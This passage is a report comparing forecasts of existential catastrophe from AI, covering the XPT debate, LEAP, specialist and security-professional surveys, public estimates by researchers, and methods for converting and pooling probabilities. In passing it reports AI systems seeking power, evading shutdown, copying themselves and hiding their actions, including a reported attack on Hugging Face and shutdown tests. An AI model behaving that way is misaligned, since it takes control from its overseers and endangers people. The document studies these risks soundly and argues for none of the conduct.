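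Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The forecasts that have since resolved don't settle the argument either, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

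Readers of the results suggested that the deadlock may have occurred because the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI, or because too few of the experts knew machine learning well. One participant recalled that people posted fewer comments as the months passed.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

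Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates.

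| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| the same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI unintentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| people use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
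| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 88% | 90% |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule, which Carlsmith would count as an existential catastrophe. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to leave people alive.

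The two sides moved slightly closer, but little of the change came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public took AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

### What did not explain the gap

In a final survey, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was not the main problem.

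Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. Participants forecast 33 candidate cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030, and estimated how likely an AI catastrophe would be if each came true. The crux that most narrowed the gap between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

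Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair of participants, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, their estimates would rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, widening the gap. If it didn't, the estimates would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%. The second outcome is more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink, by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

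These effects are small partly because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%. A 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%. A confident sceptic must therefore expect most new evidence to change their estimate very little.

Several of the questions concerned instrumental goals directly. One was whether, by 2030, an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power and its developers would try to disable or destroy it in response. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% if it happened. For the median concerned participant, both figures were 30%. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to meet the definition of power-seeking, which included hacking, but the question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system in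 response.

On another question, participants estimated the probability that researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields independently developing convergent instrumental goals. The median estimate was 65% in the concerned group and 14% in the sceptical group, but the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of the risk in either group. One concerned participant thought such examples would be easy to produce. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, so the question was probably a poor measure of it. A published example can show that a model sought resources in an experiment without showing that more capable models will do so when it matters.

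Each side also trusted its own experts. If at least three of five prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median XPT superforecaster would come to put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

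### What did explain it

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would need humans for a long time, that robots would improve slowly, and that people might decide not to deploy the most capable systems.

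The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these harms would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics 7.6%. A forecaster can therefore give a low estimate for this century and still be quite worried about later ones.

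The other main disagreement was about the goals AI systems would have (event B). In the table, the estimates differ by a factor of about 600 for AI intentionally causing extinction, compared with 17 for people using AI to cause it. Sceptics accepted that a system could develop dangerous goals but saw no good reason to think such goals more likely than others. They also argued that deception and violence have serious drawbacks, and that systems trained on human data would probably absorb human values. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach.

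Concerned participants replied that instrumental convergence would make many goals dangerous. One argued that someone would eventually build a very capable system with an unlimited goal, and that safer systems with restricted abilities might not be able to stop it.

The 600-fold gap can't all come from B, though, because extinction also requires the system to succeed. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and expected society to respond to early signs of danger. Even so, the study is better evidence than the XPT that forecasters disagree about AI's goals as well as about humanity's ability to survive them.

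Some of the differences went beyond AI. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

The medians of 20% and 0.12% describe two groups chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show how common either view is. The conditional answers were also unstable. One question asked participants to estimate the later risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a fuller version. The second figure is lower than the group's estimate without any such incidents.

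### LEAP's ninth wave

LEAP surveys a broader group than either of these projects. It began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts comes from this disagreement and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

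The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the same kind of catastrophe as the XPT, one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, panellists gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for experts:

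| Catastrophe directly caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about twelve for 2030. Panellists on both sides of the debate said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Those with lower estimates often expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

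The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median for 2100 was 15% if progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panellist, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some panellists thought AI would be involved in almost any future disaster, while others saw large risks unrelated to AI.

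Panellists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Superforecasters' low estimates of extinction in the XPT therefore don't mean they think AI is harmless.

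Other survey questions are relevant to how well people would respond. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the order didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

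Experts also expected rapid progress to make other problems worse. They gave it about a 25% chance of leading to two more authoritarian states among the ten largest economies by 2040. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $70 billion under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress.

### The dispute over the scenario question

Combining LEAP's conditional answers into a single figure requires a probability for each scenario. The obvious source is LEAP's first wave in 2025, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

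However, the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than asking for those probabilities. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election forecast, where a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

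An example simplified from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how much this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then 23% × 85% + 77% × 20%, or 35%. According to titotal, the survey scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer would be 35%, even though they think the probability of rapid progress is 23%.

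Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. But many panellists may have given their own probabilities by mistake, as one superforecaster later admitted doing. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which question each person had in mind.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that answers about a future panel can be scored, whereas people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress has been. Karger added that even someone who will call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict what everyone else will say. titotal agreed that scoring has value but recommended also asking for the probability directly. Two people might both answer 50%, one because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and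 the other because they think the panel will probably answer at random.

The correction affected one of the report's 18 questions, and Karger said it did not greatly affect the main findings. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and might have influenced people's answers. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that anyone expecting less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level.

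### One figure from several scenarios

The overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each scenario is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid).

The institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give the risk under moderate progress, but that risk presumably lies between the other two. The next table calculates the risk by 2100 using three sets of weights. The first set treats the disputed answers as probabilities. The second gives rapid progress 5%, as in the reversed example, and the third gives it 50%, which might be reasonable after METR's November report on the speed-up at Anthropic.

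| Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress | If moderate progress means a 2% risk | If it means 5% | If it means 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 3.8% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| 45%, 50%, 5% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 9.2% |

The result stays between 2% and 10% whatever weights are used, so the dispute over the scenario question matters less here than for forecasts of AI progress. The missing figure for moderate progress matters about as much as the weights.

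These totals are also approximate, because experts who think rapid progress is likely may also think it especially dangerous, and combining the group's medians would hide that. Researchers could avoid this in a future wave by asking each panellist for the probability of every scenario and the risk under each, then calculating each person's total before taking the median.

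## Estimates by people who work on AI risk

People who work on AI risk generally put the probability of catastrophe well above the median of 5% to 10% among all AI researchers. Many have spent years studying the arguments, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously. But many also chose the work because they already feared a disaster, so their estimates may be high mainly because of who joins the field.

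### Three surveys of specialists

| Survey | Replies | Event | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | existential catastrophe due to AI | none | 10% | 23% |
| Rob Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | a drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | none | 30% | about 40% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 published | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

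Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, asking them to pick the figure closest to their own probability for "an existential catastrophe due to AI (at any point in time)". The definition covered any such catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently, so it included war and deliberate misuse. The median for the next 50 years alone was 5%.

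They also asked how a catastrophe would come about if one happened. Three of their scenarios involved misaligned systems: a single system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, many systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The median respondent gave these three a combined 50%. Someone who held both median views would therefore put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 5%. Respondents' median confidence in their answers about the scenarios was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

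Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked two questions about how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% when it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

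The second version is close to a question about catastrophe from misaligned AI, but respondents interpreted it differently. One respondent's answer of 50% included futures in which people never build AI advanced enough to reach the best outcomes. On a narrower reading, that respondent would have answered about 15%. Another was unsure whether the question covered a future that was wonderful but could have been far better.

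Bensinger's median is three times that of Clarke and colleagues, even though his question left out most deliberate misuse. Part of the difference comes from MIRI staff, who gave a median of 70% and made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. But the median is still 26% after excluding both MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer. Clarke and colleagues may also have gotten lower answers because their list of probabilities had 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people enter any number.

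Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer the first version of the question with a probability above 10%, but only 58% did.

For the 2026 survey, people attending a meeting for leaders in the field were asked, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The results cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, so a response rate can't be calculated from them. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

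These leaders gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI systems that could automate more than 90% of jobs. Those with earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the dates were within a few years of each other, which limits how much of the variation they can explain.

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted the field to do more work on people using AI to seize power, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. This may reflect which problem they consider neglected, but it is a reason not to treat the 25% as an estimate of misaligned power-seeking alone.

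A critic of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of views, and guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people with those views.

### National security professionals

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed people who mostly came to AI from defence, diplomacy and technology policy. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 111 of the 350 people invited completed the survey (32%), and that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

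The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median is higher than the safety leaders' 25%, even though it covers a much shorter period. But only 26% of the same group gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%.

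Most of them must therefore have pictured a loss of control that falls well short of extinction. Some described human oversight gradually weakening as people hand over more work to AI and lose the skills to check it. In a separate question, 39% ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security. Humans could lose control of AI in this way without any system seeking power, so the 33% can't be used as an estimate of event B.

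Other answers are more relevant to whether people could correct a dangerous system (event D). While 39% of respondents were confident that reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, another 39% doubted it. When asked whether operators could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48% said it would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

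The institute also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer both to this question and to the one about the actual risk. The institute reports that 61% of those 56, or 34 people, put the actual risk at or above the level they thought society should accept. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both.

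This group also has closer ties to the AI risk field than its members' job titles suggest. The institute recruited people through professional networks and participants' recommendations, and 85% already worked on AI's risks and opportunities. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

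### Named experts in autumn 2026

Several well-known researchers made public statements in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The table adds an older estimate from LeCun.

| Person | Event | Time span | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | over 10% | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | September 2026 |
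| Neel Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | none given | at least 10% | September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year; three years | 4%; 15% | September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | existential catastrophe from AI | none given | under 1% | 2023 |

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's post, in which he also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. His figure therefore accounts for the chance that such superintelligence doesn't arise within ten years. To match his figure, someone who thought it had a 50% chance of arising by then would have to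 put the chance of extinction above 20% if it did.

Hinton gave his answer to the BBC's *Newsnight* in the same week and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He was endorsing a figure that had just become news, so his agreement with Hubinger is weaker evidence than a separate estimate would have been.

Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spoke in a video for Palisade Research, the group that ran the shutdown tests. The Reuters story *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published in the Jerusalem Post, reports that he called a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, Nanda gave a 9% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The 10% figure covers only extinction, but from any kind of AI risk and with no deadline, so it doesn't show whether he has become more worried.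 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, also took part. He told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast", which doesn't indicate how large he thinks it is.

Christiano published his figures when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says they express his beliefs and his rough sense of the problem's size, and do not come from a model that produces precise or stable estimates. If the first year passes safely, his two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the next two years, up from 4% in the first.

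Christiano also argues that training AI agents to earn as much reward as they can could motivate them to seek power and resources and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical.

LeCun's figure comes from a post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He has dismissed such percentages as gut feelings, a criticism Hinton partly accepts. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes optimists' broader arguments that companies test and monitor their systems, that people have adapted to earlier dangers such as nuclear power, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Hinton expects an AI to be able to cause chaos just by talking to people, so the last argument depends on people's ability to recognise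 and refuse dangerous requests.

Some cynics suspect that AI companies publicise the dangers because regulation would make it harder for new competitors to emerge. Hubinger's post doesn't fit that motive well. Weeks before a planned stock market listing, he said that his own employer had no plan for controlling superintelligence, and Axios notes that many people saw the post as a communications blunder. Sincere estimates can still be inaccurate, however. Readers also can't tell from these statements how common such views are, because Palisade's project was for people who wanted to share their worries.

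### Knowledge or self-selection

Self-selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one between specialists and other AI researchers. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 researchers put the risk at 30% and the rest put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. If 20% of the worried group and 1% of the others go into AI safety, and nobody changes their estimate, the new field has 200 worried members and 90 others, and its average estimate is 21%.

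Sceptics may also be less likely to answer such surveys, as *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out. Clarke and colleagues' 56% response rate reduces this problem among people in the field, but it can't correct for the absence of people who heard the arguments, found them weak and took other jobs.

The two explanations also overlap. A researcher might study the arguments, come to believe them and change careers as a result. In that case, knowledge caused the selection. The important figure is the proportion of people who become convinced after studying the arguments seriously, whether or not they join the field.

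Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior staff know more about what is coming. But disagreement about AI's dangers was one reason people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so its most senior employees may have been the most worried from the start.

There is some evidence that the gap reflects a difference in knowledge. The ESPAI respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates, and *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that many machine-learning researchers don't treat extinction as a real possibility, even if they give a probability when asked. If so, these researchers did not reach their low estimates by weighing the case and rejecting it.

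Severin Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading warnings about technology changes people's opinions about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part. They rated statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved only slightly, and by similar amounts whichever passage people read. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

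Field's results also suggest that safety researchers are more worried than academics and industry staff mainly because they doubt that people could correct a dangerous system, and only slightly because they think one more likely to arise. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.7 on the claim that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, while academics and industry staff averaged about 3.4. On the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and industry staff 2.7. Fewer than a dozen safety researchers took part, so the numbers are rough and the pattern may not hold.

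The sceptics recruited by Rosenberg and colleagues provide stronger evidence that knowledge isn't enough, since eight weeks of reading and debate barely changed their median estimate. However, the organisers had chosen them for their low estimates, so this result doesn't show what an undecided person would conclude.

A better test would start before people join the field. AI safety training programmes could ask every applicant for an estimate and ask again several years later, including applicants they narrowly rejected and people who had since left the field. If successful applicants started with high estimates that hardly changed, selection would explain most of the gap. If their estimates rose from about 5% while those of the narrowly rejected applicants stayed there, something about working in the field would be responsible.

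Specialists' high estimates could still come from pressure to agree with colleagues. A randomised trial could separate this from the effect of learning the arguments by giving outsiders several months to study them without contact with the field. A large rise in the outsiders' estimates would favour learning as the explanation, while little change would suggest that specialists' high estimates come mainly from who chooses to enter the field or from specialists' influence on one another.

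## How to compare figures from different surveys

In March 2026, people who came to a talk at Harvard University about AI and human extinction answered a question adapted from the 2023 ESPAI survey. AI researchers had given a median of 5%. The Harvard audience's median, before the talk began, was between 40% and 60%. To work out what such a gap means, a reader can check six features of the two figures:

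1. the event
2. the time span
3. the conditions respondents had to assume
4. the people who answered
5. the answer format, such as any number, a list of ranges or odds
6. the statistic, usually a median or a mean

A feature that two surveys share can't explain any of the gap between their figures. When a feature differs, the reader has to convert one of the figures, work out how much the difference could affect them, or accept that they aren't comparable.

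### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after Soares spoke. Like ESPAI's general question, its question covered extinction or similarly severe disempowerment and had no deadline. Both surveys report medians, but they differed in conditions, format and respondents.

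People answering the Harvard question had to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This should raise their estimates, but only by a limited amount. The overall chance of catastrophe can't be lower than the chance that companies go unimpeded multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case. So someone whose overall estimate is 5% can give 50% under this condition only if they think companies have at most a 10% chance of going unimpeded. That would require remarkable confidence in regulators, so the condition probably explains only part of the gap.

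ESPAI respondents could enter any number, while the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges. The middle range, 40–60%, was labeled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who had no idea what the probability was.

Answers to another question are the best evidence that the audience itself was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When asked the same question with identical wording, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI advanced a lot between these surveys, but people who chose to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were probably worried already.

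Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was already 34 percentage points higher than ESPAI's. The event raised it by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to explain the high starting point, because attendees who had read a lot about it gave much the same initial estimates as those who had read little.

### The main estimates side by side

| Estimate | Event | Time span | Condition | People | Format | Figure |
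|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | extinction or severe disempowerment | no deadline | none | 1,321 AI researchers | any number | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | the same, through inability to control AI | no deadline | none | 661 AI researchers | any number | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | "extremely bad" outcome | long run | HLMI exists | 2,704 AI researchers | 100% divided among five outcomes | median 5%, mean 9% |
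| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | extinction or severe disempowerment | no deadline | companies largely unimpeded | 89 people at a talk | seven ranges | median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| XPT, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | none | 29 AI experts | percentage | median 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | none | superforecasters | percentage | median 0.38% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | by 2100 | rapid progress to 2030 | expert panel | percentage | median 10% |
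| Carlsmith, 2021 | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | none | one person | product of six answers | about 5%, later over 10% |
| Good Judgment, 2023 | the same | by 2070 | none | 21 superforecasters | direct estimate | median 1% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | existential catastrophe due to AI | no deadline | none | 75 safety and governance researchers | choice from a list | median 10%, mean 23% |
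| Bensinger, 2021 | drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | no deadline | none | 44 safety researchers | any number | median 30%, mean about 40% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | by 2100 | none | 59 leaders in the field | a number | median 25%, mean 34% |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | AI operates outside human control | ten years | none | 111 security professionals | a number | median 33% |
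| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | ten years | none | one person | public statement | over 10% |

Few pairs of rows differ in just one feature. The two XPT rows differ only in who answered, so the eightfold gap between them reflects a real disagreement between the two groups. The first two ESPAI rows differ only in how the question described the event. The security professionals' 33% and Hubinger's 10% cover the same time span but differ in almost every other feature.

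### Events and conditions

An event that includes another must be at least as likely as the other. AI Impacts uses this rule to combine its three extinction questions. At least half of the people who saw each question answered 5% or more, and the general question covers everything in the two narrower ones. If respondents were consistent, at least half of the whole sample would therefore answer 5% or more to the general question. Grace warns that nobody knows how much of this probability is for literal extinction. Several respondents mentioned other terrible outcomes in their comments, so reporting the figure as a 5% chance of extinction overstates the finding.

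Conditions can also push estimates down. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the severity of various harms over five years in two scenarios. One scenario assumed that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. An estimate from that scenario would not be directly comparable with one that assumes companies are unimpeded. Before comparing the two, a reader would have to weight each scenario by its probability, as with LEAP's scenarios.

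### Ten years and a century

If the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *t* years can be converted to a period of *T* years:

1 − (1 − p)^(T/t).

A 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years means a 90% chance of getting through the decade without one. The chance of getting through ten such decades is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance of catastrophe within a century. For small probabilities, multiplying the risk per decade by the number of decades is nearly as accurate. A risk of 1% per decade comes to 9.6% per century, close to the 10% that multiplication gives.

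A constant rate suits a danger that returns every year, such as an accidental nuclear launch. It is a poor assumption if most of the danger comes when AI first overtakes people, because those who survive that transition don't face it again. Suppose the transition has a 50% chance of happening within ten years and a 90% chance within a century, and that it leads to catastrophe 20% of the time. The risk is then 10% over ten years, as before, but only 18% over the century.

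The XPT's forecasts show how inaccurate it can be to assume a constant annual risk. AI experts gave extinction a 0.02% chance by 2030, or about 0.0025% a year from the 2022 tournament. At that rate the risk by 2100 would be 0.2%, but their median forecast was 3%, 15 times as high. Their figures imply a risk of about 0.054% a year between 2030 and 2050, then 0.038% a year until 2100. That pattern fits a danger that peaks around a transition. The superforecasters' implied rate is lower but keeps rising after 2050, as it might if they expected the transition later.

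*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts XPT answers into yearly risks from 2023 to 2100. These figures are suitable for comparing AI with nuclear war over the same period, but they don't estimate the risk for next year.

The conversion can also make people who agree seem to disagree. If the yearly risk is constant, the summit leaders' 25% by 2100 becomes just under 4% over the first ten years, well below Hubinger's figure. But the median leader expected AI to be able to automate most jobs by 2033, so many of them probably thought the risk in the first decade was much higher than 4%.

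An event can't be less likely over a longer period than over a shorter one within that period. Someone who puts the probability of extinction within ten years at 10% must put it at 10% or more by 2100, but could consistently say 12% or 90%. Respondents may not pay much attention to the period, though. ESPAI's median was 5% both with a 100-year deadline and without one.

### Turning many answers into one

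Suppose five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The mean is 19.2% and the median is 5%. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. Each probability *p* becomes odds of p/(1 − p), and the fifth root of the product of the five odds is 0.0499, which is equivalent to a probability of 4.8%.

Changing one answer shows what each method responds to:

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
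|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| the 70% becomes 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |
| the 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |

Taking the mean of the five estimates assumes that each is equally likely to be the correct probability. If that is true, the mean is also the probability to use when betting. The mean hardly changes if an estimate of one in a thousand is replaced with one in a million.

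The median is the middle answer. Using it means assuming that an extreme answer shows which side of the middle someone is on, but not how far away the truth is. Jokes and typing errors therefore have little effect on the median, but in a survey of five people, the two with the highest answers could also raise them to 99% without changing it.

The geometric mean of odds compares answers by the ratio of their odds, so lowering an answer from 1% to 0.1% affects the result about as much as raising one from 5% to 35%. This makes sense if people choose their tiny numbers carefully. If they don't, one careless answer can cut the result to a quarter of its value, as in the last row. An answer of zero makes the result zero, so *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves out the zeros, which raises the result by dropping the most sceptical people.

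Pooling helps on questions with known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median XPT forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But none of the three methods can correct an error that most respondents share. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that this avoidance can carry over to pooled estimates.

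Forecasters sometimes move the pooled figure further from 50%. Squaring the odds, for instance, would turn 4.8% into 0.25%. They normally decide how far to move it by looking at similar questions with known answers, which don't exist for human extinction. If most of the group is wrong, the adjustment makes the error worse.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

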